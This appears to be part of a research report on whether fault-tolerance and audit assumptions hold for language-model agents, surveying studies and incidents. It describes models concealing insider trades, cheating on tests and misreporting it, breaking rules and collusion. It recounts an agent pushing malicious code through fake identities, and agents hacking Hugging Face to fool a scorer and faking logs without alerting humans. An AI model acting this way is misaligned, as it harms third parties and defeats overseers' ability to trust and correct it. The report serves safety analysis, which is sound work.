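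Shkolnikov rebuilt the trading scenario with two models whose probabilities anyone can inspect, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The manager, Amy, asked whether non-public information had reached the trader before the announcement. In one version she knew only what was in the report, and in another she had already seen the tip. When Amy hadn't seen the tip, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher than when she had, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The trade was the same in both versions, so errors that don't depend on the chance of being caught can't explain the difference.

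The size of the effect depended heavily on how Amy phrased her question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively phrased questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively phrased ones. If the models had only been calculating whether a lie would work, the phrasing shouldn't have mattered this much.

The models also didn't pursue the trader's goal consistently. Shkolnikov told the trader to maximise quarterly returns, and made concealment either preserve the gains or forfeit them. A model that pursued the goal would have concealed less when concealment lost money. But the instruction increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 points for Qwen. Shkolnikov calls this result exploratory because the models did badly on checks that they had taken in the payoffs.

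In the last experiment, the prompt warned that compliance staff would review every report and reverse any trade that the report traced to a non-public source. This warning gave the trader a motive to lie, and some prompts also told it which lie to tell. Compared with the motive alone, the added instruction increased the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Both models deceived much more readily when told how than when they had to work it out from the incentives. Both are fairly small, and larger models may differ.

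### An auditor who reviews every change

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested whether the prospect of an audit reduces cheating. It used 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task asked for a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The prompt told the model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. A model cheated if it edited the test file or wrote code to satisfy the contradictory test.

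The prompt in half of the episodes also included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change afterwards. Each figure in the table comes from 60 episodes.

| Model | Developer | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95% | 43% |
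| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Alibaba | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 100% | 100% |

Ozer and Nti preregistered the prediction that the notice would reduce cheating. Across the five models in the preregistered part of the study, cheating fell, but the drop was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.093). They added Kimi and Gemini later, and the comparison of individual models is exploratory. Still, the drops for GPT-5.6 and especially Kimi are too large to be likely by chance.

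Carelessness doesn't explain the cheating. Ozer and Nti had two language models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the 467 cheating episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had cheated. In 97 percent of the episodes, both judges found that the reasoning showed the model had recognised the conflict between test and specification. In 35 percent, the reasoning included the question of whether a grader or auditor would notice.

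The models may still have misjudged which instruction mattered more. Ozer and Nti ran 280 further episodes with a prompt that also said the specification takes priority and reporting a conflict is acceptable, and none of the seven models cheated. An opponent that harms whenever it can would have kept cheating. But the added text both clarified what the user wanted and reduced what the model could gain by cheating, so the result doesn't show whether the models had cheated earlier because they misunderstood the user or because they calculated that they would gain from it.

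The notice made no difference to how DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini behaved, but that does not prove they would ignore every audit either. The notice included a promise of review but no penalty, and by the break-even calculation, even certain detection does not deter an adversary that loses nothing when caught.

Kimi looks most like a covert adversary in the table, but it didn't hide its cheating. It explained the conflict clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes and disclosed it at least partly in the rest. Gemini never explained the conflict clearly, and in 64 of its 120 episodes its report stated or implied that the code followed the specification, yet the auditor made no difference to its behavior. The covert adversary model assumes that the same cheater both avoids detection and responds to the risk of it, but here Gemini did the avoiding and Kimi responded to the risk.

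The reasons a model gives for honesty are also a poor guide to whether audits will deter it. In a separate questionnaire, Ozer and Nti asked the models to imagine that they had human impulses and to choose between an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals and never mainly cited the risk of being caught. DeepSeek mainly cited that risk, or damage to its standing, in 17 refusals, and Qwen did so in 36. Yet of these three models, only GPT-5.6 responded to the auditor in the programming tasks.

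In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), telling models in the prompt that someone was monitoring their reasoning had almost no effect on how often that reasoning mentioned hints placed in the questions. The models mentioned the hints in 20.7 percent of ordinary trials and 21.8 percent of trials with the monitoring notice. When asked afterwards, they confirmed having seen the hint in 99.4 percent of the ordinary trials, which the study takes as proof that they omitted it deliberately.

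A model could confirm that the hint was present without ever having decided to keep quiet about it, because the hint was in the text all along. Shkolnikov asked models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they named a choice, although nothing in the earlier state could have distinguished one choice from another. A model's later account is therefore weak evidence of what it had decided before.

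Cues unrelated to audits can also change how often a model cheats. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), DeepSeek agents cheated in 78.3 percent of episodes when another agent was silent. The rate rose to 98.3 percent after that agent sent a message in favour of cheating, and fell to 45 percent after an honest one. The auditor changed DeepSeek's rate far less. So an audit notice may also work by indicating what people expect, rather than by changing an estimate of risk.

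### When a fine makes compliance worse

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, varied the penalty as well. Twelve models played a purchasing assistant that had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation required an environmental certificate for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200 dollars and the cheapest uncertified one 2,800, so obeying the rule cost 2,400 dollars. The prompt told the assistant to watch costs, and described enforcement in one of four ways:

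| Stated chance of an audit | Fine | Audit probability above which obeying is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| not mentioned | not mentioned | unknown |
| unlikely | $2,400 | none |
| possible | $4,800 | 50% |
| likely | $7,200 | 33% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that the company keeps its saving even when it pays the fine. With a 2,400-dollar fine, the two choices would leave the company equally well off only if an audit were certain.

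When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. Adding the unlikely audit and the small fine reduced compliance to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B. Gemini returned to 100 percent when the audit was likely and the fine large. Five models, among them GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.1 Fast, still obeyed every time with the small fine. (Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so differences of a few points mean nothing.)

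Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. They argue that ordinary deterrence can't explain why adding a penalty reduces compliance. But models also read in the notice that an audit was unlikely. If a model had previously acted as if enforcement was strict, the notice would be evidence that enforcement was weak, and a model with a covert disposition would be expected to cheat more. The main experiment always changed the fine and the chance of an audit together, so it can't show which one mattered.

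Other results are consistent with models responding to perceived risk. With a neutrally worded rule and weak enforcement, Grok chose a certified supplier in 8 percent of trials. When the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined, it did so in 92 percent. Gemini's rate rose from 12 to 80 percent.

The company, though, stood to receive the gain and pay any fine, and in 96 percent of 6,743 violations the assistant mentioned the regulation it was about to break. In this, the models resembled an employee who advises the boss to risk a fine rather than a covert adversary of the boss. An ordinary deadline also had a stronger effect than most threats. With weak enforcement and neutral wording, compliance fell to 9 percent or less in all twelve models when the employee said the order was urgent, although urgency changed neither the fine nor the chance of an audit.

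*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) applied audits during training instead of describing them in a prompt. It varied the audit probability p and the penalty F but kept p · F = 1, for example with a penalty of 50 in 2 percent of cases or 5 in 20 percent. A risk-neutral cheater would treat these alike. Frequent small penalties worked better. A judge preferred the trained model's answers more often as p rose, by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

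Human offenders also seem to respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. But a language model can show this pattern in training without weighing anything. The study attributes part of the effect to rare, large penalties making the training signal noisier. Frequent audits may therefore work even on models with no covert disposition, which is good news for a company that can run them.

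Training against detected behaviour can also make a model look as if it weighs the chance of being caught. Ozer and Nti cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to hide their cheating from monitors that read their reasoning. If training penalises only the cheating that a monitor catches, a model may learn to behave differently when a prompt resembles a monitored situation, even if it has no stable aim that it pursues in secret.

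### When a model takes the situation for a test

A model with a covert disposition should behave better when it suspects a test, because somebody is then likely to be watching. Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence for this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the study placed models from several developers in a fictional company, where they could send emails and read confidential information. Their business goals were harmless at first but then came into conflict with the company's plans, and models from every developer sometimes responded with blackmail or leaks to competitors. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) cites the study as evidence that models behave well when they recognise an evaluation and worse when they believe the situation is real.

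Such comparisons rely on what a model writes about its situation, which researchers don't assign at random. Details that make a run seem artificial may also make blackmail seem less useful. A model that calls a scenario fictional may also follow the conventions of fiction.

Asking a model whether it is being tested can also make it suspect a test. *I must delete the evidence* gave four models scenarios about covering up crimes and asked them whether they were in an evaluation or in real use. Claude Sonnet 4 always answered that it was an evaluation, and GPT 5.2 did so in seven of ten runs. The transcripts showed that the models took the question itself as a sign of a test, so we can't tell from their answers what they would have assumed without it.

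*CheatBench* (2026) avoided this by looking for suspicions that agents expressed without being asked. It found that the nine agents it compared didn't cheat less in episodes where they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty. This counts against a covert disposition as a general account of cheating. The wording of the task again mattered a great deal. In one chess task, cheating fell sharply when the researchers asked agents to demonstrate their ability against other players instead of asking them to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms".

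In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates of misconduct. They put ten models into situations in which an agent could break safety rules to protect itself from shutdown or to serve a user's interests. Most models broke the rules in more than 65 percent of cases. However, a program had rewritten each scenario until the conflict was sharp enough, and half of the available actions were harmful, so these rates can't be applied to ordinary work.

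When the simulated environment gave no feedback, misconduct rose to 98.7 percent. Agents also learn from feedback what their actions have caused, so the rise may not be a response to being unobserved. Wang and colleagues report that models with stronger reasoning moved from strategic deception towards direct violations, which made up 80 percent. If better reasoning made models better at weighing the risk of detection, one would expect them to move towards deception instead.

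### Mistakes that serve no aim

Some harmful actions look like plain errors. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by clicking through screens, on tasks where a fact about a person made the final action harmful. In 98.8 percent of the harmful runs without a reasoning step, the agents never mentioned that fact. When they reasoned and were asked for a judgment, they said one should stop in 90 to 97 percent of the harmful tasks, but in 9 to 15 percent of the harmless versions.

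Yet asking for this judgment just before the final click reduced harmful actions by only 11.5 percentage points with reasoning and 5.3 without. Agents often failed to use a fact they had read several screens earlier. An audit would not help much with these failures, because they involve no decision to cheat. *SEAM* cautions that written reasoning may not reflect what drives an action, so a fact the agent didn't mention could still have played a part.

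Repeating the same task is another way to look for an aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the company runs the model a hundred times on the same invoice. If the model enters the same wrong account number every time, the error is all bias, which a fixed aim or a fixed misunderstanding would produce. If it enters a different wrong number each time, the error is mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, for failures that are always the same, to 1, for failures with no consistent direction.

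Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error due to variance across repeated attempts for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI risk. This share grew as models reasoned for longer and took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest, although this second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

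That conclusion is less reassuring for the payment system than it sounds, because the measure can't distinguish a slip from a deliberate gamble. Count a false invoice as 1 and a genuine one as 0, and let q be the probability that the model proposes a false one. With squared errors, the average error is q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q). Error-incoherence is therefore

q(1 − q)/q = 1 − q.

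A model that makes an honest mistake in 5 percent of identical runs scores 0.95, and so does one that cheats at random in 5 percent of them to avoid attracting attention. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which cheated in every episode Ozer and Nti ran, would score 0. To tell the first two models apart, the company would have to change the audit rate and see whether the number of false invoices changes too.

The choice of tasks also limits the result. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a clear right answer, and they believe training had not rewarded the models for anything else on those tasks. They worry that bias will come to dominate where training does reward the wrong thing. Cheating on contradictory tests may be such a case, if training rewarded models for passing tests.

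### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that some of the agents it was testing had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to break into. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. In 10 of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test.

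Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such actions occurred in about one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs and in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent against a real person without specific instructions.

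Random error doesn't produce a campaign like this, in which each step served the same goal. But AISI had set that goal, which was to solve the challenge. It had also deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the challenge couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

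In the other 112 runs, AISI found no such actions, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. That is hard to reconcile with an opponent that harms whenever it can. (It doesn't rule out one that waits.)

The edited activity looks more like that of a covert adversary, since the agent covered its tracks once somebody became suspicious. But it was hiding from the maintainer, whose approval it needed, so the concealment was part of the attack. AISI describes no attempt to hide from AISI itself. The agent did use Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, but it did so to get around restrictions on GitHub, and the Tor traffic set off AISI's alarm.

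AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that everything was part of a fictional test. AISI's monitoring was also the same throughout, so the 19 actions can't be compared with the agent's behavior under different monitoring. A test for a covert disposition would repeat the runs inside a closed network and announce live monitoring in a random half of them.

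## Do copies of a language model fail independently?

Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections are for groups of components and hold only if enough of the group keeps working when one member fails. A fault bound assumes that at most t of n components are faulty, accountability needs at least one correct witness, and the BAR model assumes that rational components don't collude. These assumptions are doubtful when a company runs several copies of one language model, because the copies have the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) and usually get the same instructions.

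### What a shared flaw does to a vote

Suppose four copies of the model vote on each invoice, and each copy gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. Four components tolerate one fault, so two wrong votes are enough to void the guarantee. If the copies err independently, the probability of at least two errors is

1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 · 0.05 · 0.95³ ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percent. If they all err on the same invoices, it is 5 percent, the same as for a single copy. Adding copies helps only in the independent case. With thirteen copies, which tolerate four faults, the probability of too many errors falls to about 0.03 percent if they are independent and stays at 5 percent if they are not.

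Real copies are somewhere in between. The software picks each copy's words at random, so two copies may answer differently on the same invoice. Let p(x) be the probability that the model errs on invoice x. If the copies don't communicate, their errors on a given invoice are independent, and the probability that two of them both err, averaged over all invoices, is

E[p(x)²] = (E[p(x)])² + Var(p(x)).

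The first term on the right is how often both copies would err if they were fully independent, 0.25 percent here. The variance measures how unevenly the errors are spread across invoices. If every invoice has the same 5 percent chance of error, the variance is zero and voting works as well as it can. If the model always fails on one invoice in twenty and never on the others, both copies err together on 5 percent of invoices.

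Even a small shared flaw limits what voting can achieve. Suppose every copy errs on the same 1 percent of invoices, and independent errors on the others bring each copy's error rate to 5 percent. The number of wrong copies then exceeds the limit on 1.9 percent of invoices with four copies and on 1 percent with thirteen. Adding more copies can't bring that rate below 1 percent.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors vary more between attempts when models reason for longer. This favors voting, because extra copies remove this kind of error. Voting would also work against a misaligned model that cheats at random in 5 percent of runs, but it would fail against one that cheats whenever it sees a particular supplier's name, because every copy would see the name and cheat.

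The same problem affects witnesses. If a tenth of the components are faulty for unrelated reasons, the probability that nine randomly chosen witnesses are all faulty is one in a billion. But if the witnesses are copies of the component they watch, whatever made it misbehave may affect all nine.

A designer who can't rule out a shared flaw should count all copies of a model as one component. Twelve copies can in theory tolerate three faults, but if they come from three models with four copies each, a flaw in one model makes four copies faulty. To tolerate a flaw in one model, the group needs at least four models that have not learned the same mistake.

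### Groups with a saboteur

In other experiments, researchers add a saboteur to a group of language-model agents. The saboteur is usually a fixed script or a model that follows orders. These experiments can show how a group copes with sabotage, but not whether a misaligned model would commit it or whether its copies would join in.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of Qwen3 models could agree on a number. The agents had no preferred number and only had to settle on one that an honest agent had started with. With no malicious agents present, they succeeded in 41.6 percent of 600 runs. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen. The larger of the two models tested succeeded in 75.4 percent of runs, but in only 59.1 percent when the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present.

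Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents. The saboteurs were also Qwen3 models, prompted to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. The groups succeeded even less often, nearly always because they ran out of time and hardly ever because they settled on a bad number. But the saboteurs' prompt told them that they would win if the deadline passed, and suggested that voting to continue was usually best. With four saboteurs, stopping before the deadline required the votes of all eight honest agents. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a saboteur with another aim would do.

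An agent can also give wrong answers without meaning to. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, call an agent "faulty" if it follows the protocol but makes mistakes, and "adversarial" if it ignores the protocol. Both count as Byzantine, and the other agents can't tell them apart. In the experiments, the faulty agents were two copies of a weaker model, alongside four copies of a stronger one. The single adversary always reported complete confidence in its answers.

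An earlier method that relied on such claims reduced the strong copies' accuracy on mathematics problems from 81 to 50 percent when all seven agents could exchange messages. Lee and colleagues instead have each agent score the others' answers, discard up to three that score lower than its own, and revise its answer. With this method, accuracy fell only to 78 percent. An adversary can no longer inflate its own score, but each agent's scores still come from its own model. If the strong copies share a blind spot, they may all give a high score to the same wrong answer.

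*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses separate evaluators and combines their scores in a way that tolerates a dishonest minority. Its Byzantine workers were ordinary models whose answers had advertisements inserted and numbers randomly changed. Byzantine evaluators gave these answers full marks and honest answers zero. The method can't correct a mistake shared by the honest majority of evaluators.

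Honest copies can also react alike to a saboteur. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which four players each hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. A player who chooses the hare always gets 3, and one who chooses the stag gets nothing if anyone else chooses the hare. The saboteur followed a fixed rule of announcing "stag" and then hunting the hare.

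That made full cooperation impossible. In the first round, 98 percent of the other players chose the stag, but in the second only 43 percent did. DeepSeek-V3 switched to the hare for good in all 19 of its trials and Mixtral in all 13, while Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13. A group of DeepSeek copies would therefore probably all give up on the stag at once. Some of this uniformity comes from the settings, which removed most of the randomness from the models' answers. The pattern also depends on the number of players, since GPT-4o switched permanently in all 27 trials with four players but in only 10 of 27 with five or six.

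El Mir and colleagues also made cooperation collapse without a saboteur. When they told the players that each could see messages from only two neighbours, all four chose the stag in 5 percent of rounds. When they hid the same messages without saying so, and left out the number of players, all four chose it in every round. By the usual count, the number of faulty players, f, was zero in both cases, and a change in the shared prompt was enough to make the group fail.

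Testing one copy alone may not reveal how a group will behave. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B decide whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it. The copies met in pairs, remembered their last five meetings and got a reward for matching their partner's choice. Two alerts differed only in whether one minor record was missing. A copy on its own dismissed the two alerts at rates about 4 percentage points apart, but the gap grew to 28 points in a group.

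The saboteurs in this experiment always dismissed the alert and gave a fixed justification in the style of a senior analyst. When two of the twelve copies were saboteurs, the others dismissed a borderline alert 61 percent of the time. With five saboteurs, the rate was 68 percent. Magistrali and Shani had used the group's behaviour before the attack to forecast these rates to within one percentage point. After they removed or replaced the saboteurs, the average moved back towards its original level.

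Fault bounds assume that a correct component stays correct whatever the faulty ones tell it. In this experiment, each extra saboteur also changed the votes of the others, so the damage was greater than the number of saboteurs suggests. This result has limited application elsewhere because the prompt rewarded conformity and dismissing that particular alert was not clearly wrong.

### The message board

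In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning.

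About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the internal model a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

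The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and many explored a shared store from which they could install software.

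On the evening of 8 July, one agent realised that it could create folders in this store and that other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. According to METR, they could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their records to see how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent the following days trying to fool this check, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had none. Voting could not have corrected the mistake, because the agents had drawn the same conclusion from the same paper or learned it from one another.

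The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with the grading and falsify their own records. Agents faked the output of commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all in small tests. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it discovered that it could upload a manipulated dataset and make Hugging Face's servers reveal files. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and the agents spread through the company's systems.

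At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended them. Copies that run on the same infrastructure can therefore also crash together, so the number of faulty copies can exceed the assumed bound even when the only faults are crashes, the mildest class.

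Agents had set up such a channel before. METR reports that they had used improvised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

### What the agents wanted

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. An analysis of the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and in helping other agents in 21. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

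These figures come from copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used because the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, and METR noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the copy that reviewed this did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second copy, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission.

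METR found no sign that the reviewers were lying, though it couldn't rule this out. Even an honest copy of the payment model would therefore be a poor auditor, because it might accept the same excuses as the model that proposed the false invoice.

### Collusion without a common payoff

In this incident, agents that had no intended way to communicate built their own, divided up the work and accepted orders from coordinators. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys. The agents protected their plans with the same tool that protects honest components from forged messages.

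Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the others learn how the scorer worked. They ran experiments that could make them fail their task or end their run, and left behind small programs that would report to the board after they had stopped. An agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to do this. When others pressed it, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," and gave in.

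Equilibria that resist coalitions don't cover such behaviour, because they don't rule out plans in which some members lose so that others can gain. The bait in *TRAP*, a payment to a conspirator who betrays the rest, might also fail to tempt an agent that accepts a loss to help its partners.

But the agents also considered their own interests. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed the imagined scorer would fail them anyway. Another agent removed its reporting program shortly before submitting because it put the risk to its own task above the benefit to the group.

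Another possible explanation is the agents' training. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have taken requests on the board as instructions. METR did not investigate this. If this explanation is right, the agents were obeying one another rather than pursuing a common aim, but a protocol that assumes no collusion fails in both cases.

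The incident also doesn't show that 700 copies would have made the same decision separately, because the news spread from agent to agent. Participation rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent of the agents on the board after one of them confirmed that the dataset trick worked. Some similarities did arise without contact. Two agents each invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the later one apparently didn't know of the earlier attempt. Agents also understood messages that seemed too cryptic to make sense, and METR suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models. Using two models didn't prevent the collusion, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

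### The agents that stayed out

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board didn't take part in the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined, some perhaps only briefly. Most of the other agents that didn't join had probably stopped running by the time it began. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, so their absence from the attack isn't evidence of restraint either.

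METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers but continued to use stolen credentials. A third asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Going by its name on the board, the objecting agent was the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

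None of them alerted a human. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others reasoned that they had no way to report, although they didn't look for one.

An accountable protocol needs only one correct witness, but that witness must report what it sees. The agent that declined to join was no use as a witness because it stayed silent, and an outside observer couldn't distinguish it from an agent that had noticed nothing. In PeerReview, reporting is part of the program that every witness runs. Nobody had told these agents to report or given them a channel for it, so the incident doesn't show whether a copy explicitly told to report the others would have done so.

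## Where do the weaker assumptions break down for a language model?

Researchers designed the weaker adversary models for servers, companies and people. A server has a fixed identity and a written protocol, and companies and people also own things they could lose. A language model may have no fixed identity, no written protocol and nothing it could lose.

### The running copy, the weights or the supplier

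In PeerReview, every machine has its own signing key, so evidence against a key implicates one machine, which the others can cut off. But when a language model proposes a false invoice, the company could blame the running copy, the weights or the firm that supplies the model.

Blaming the running copy achieves little, because it would have stopped after the day's mail anyway. The next copy starts from the same weights and will probably handle the same mail the same way.

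Treating the weights as the faulty party makes more sense if the fault lies in what the model learned. But then every other copy also counts as faulty, including those that work honestly for other customers. If the developer retrains the model slightly and renames it, it's unclear whether the result is still the same faulty party.

The supplier firm fits the theory best. It has a legal identity and money for a deposit, and it may control the software that signs the model's proposals. The evidence then proves the firm responsible, whatever happened inside the model. This gives the firm a reason to test its model carefully, but it doesn't deter the model, which loses nothing when the firm pays.

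Long-term memory makes blame harder to assign. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document can alter an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. The copy that proposes the false invoice may never have seen the document. A signed proposal identifies that copy, but the company would also need a record of who wrote each memory and why.

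The company also can't be sure which model it is using. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of vendors that all offered the model Kimi K2. Some vendors' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference version, by a rough measure of how the model used tools. The company has to establish which model wrote an output before it can hold anyone accountable for it.

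### Can an auditor replay a language model?

PeerReview finds faults by running a program again on the same inputs, so the program must give the same output each time. Language models usually don't, partly because the software picks their words at random. The model calculates a number, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In a common method, the software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token i with the highest value of

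ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the logit, gᵢ is the noise and T, the temperature, sets how much the noise matters. A computer generates the noise from a starting number called a seed. If the supplier logs the seed, an auditor can reproduce the noise exactly.

The logits themselves are harder to reproduce. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Servers process many requests together, and the order of additions can depend on how many there are. A tiny difference in the logits can change which of two almost tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times without random sampling, produced 80 different outputs.

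According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that the differences came mainly from the changing number of requests. The company rewrote the calculations so that this number no longer affected the results, and 1,000 runs gave identical outputs. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the faster calculations but checks them by repeating them in a fixed form before releasing tokens to the user.

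Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, on two small models. Most of the logits matched for Llama 3.1 8B, but for Gemma 3 4B all four configurations had mismatches in every kind of test. In vLLM, dividing the same prompt into different chunks changed the logits in all 90 comparisons. They then built their own program, with a machine-checked proof that such choices make no difference. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons but is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang. Exact replay is therefore possible if the model, hardware and software stay the same, but the company can't assume that a setting labelled "deterministic" provides it.

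If the auditor uses different hardware, some tokens will differ even when everyone is honest. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how large the differences are. The auditor gives a trusted copy of the model the prompt and the finished text, reproduces the noise and calculates for each token

δ = (score of the token the auditor's copy prefers) − (score of the token the supplier reported).

If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. In tests, this was true of over 98 percent of tokens. With 300 tokens, an auditor could reliably detect that a supplier had stored the weights at lower precision to save money.

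This evidence is weaker than two contradictory signatures. The auditor sets the threshold for suspicion using test runs on honest machines, so an honest supplier may occasionally exceed it. An average over hundreds of tokens could also hide one changed digit in an account number. Cryptographic proofs that the supplier ran the right calculation would avoid both problems, but at the speeds Karvonen and colleagues cite, a proof for a 2,000-token answer would take weeks. Replay also requires the weights, so if the supplier keeps them secret, the company must rely on an auditor whom the supplier trusts with them.

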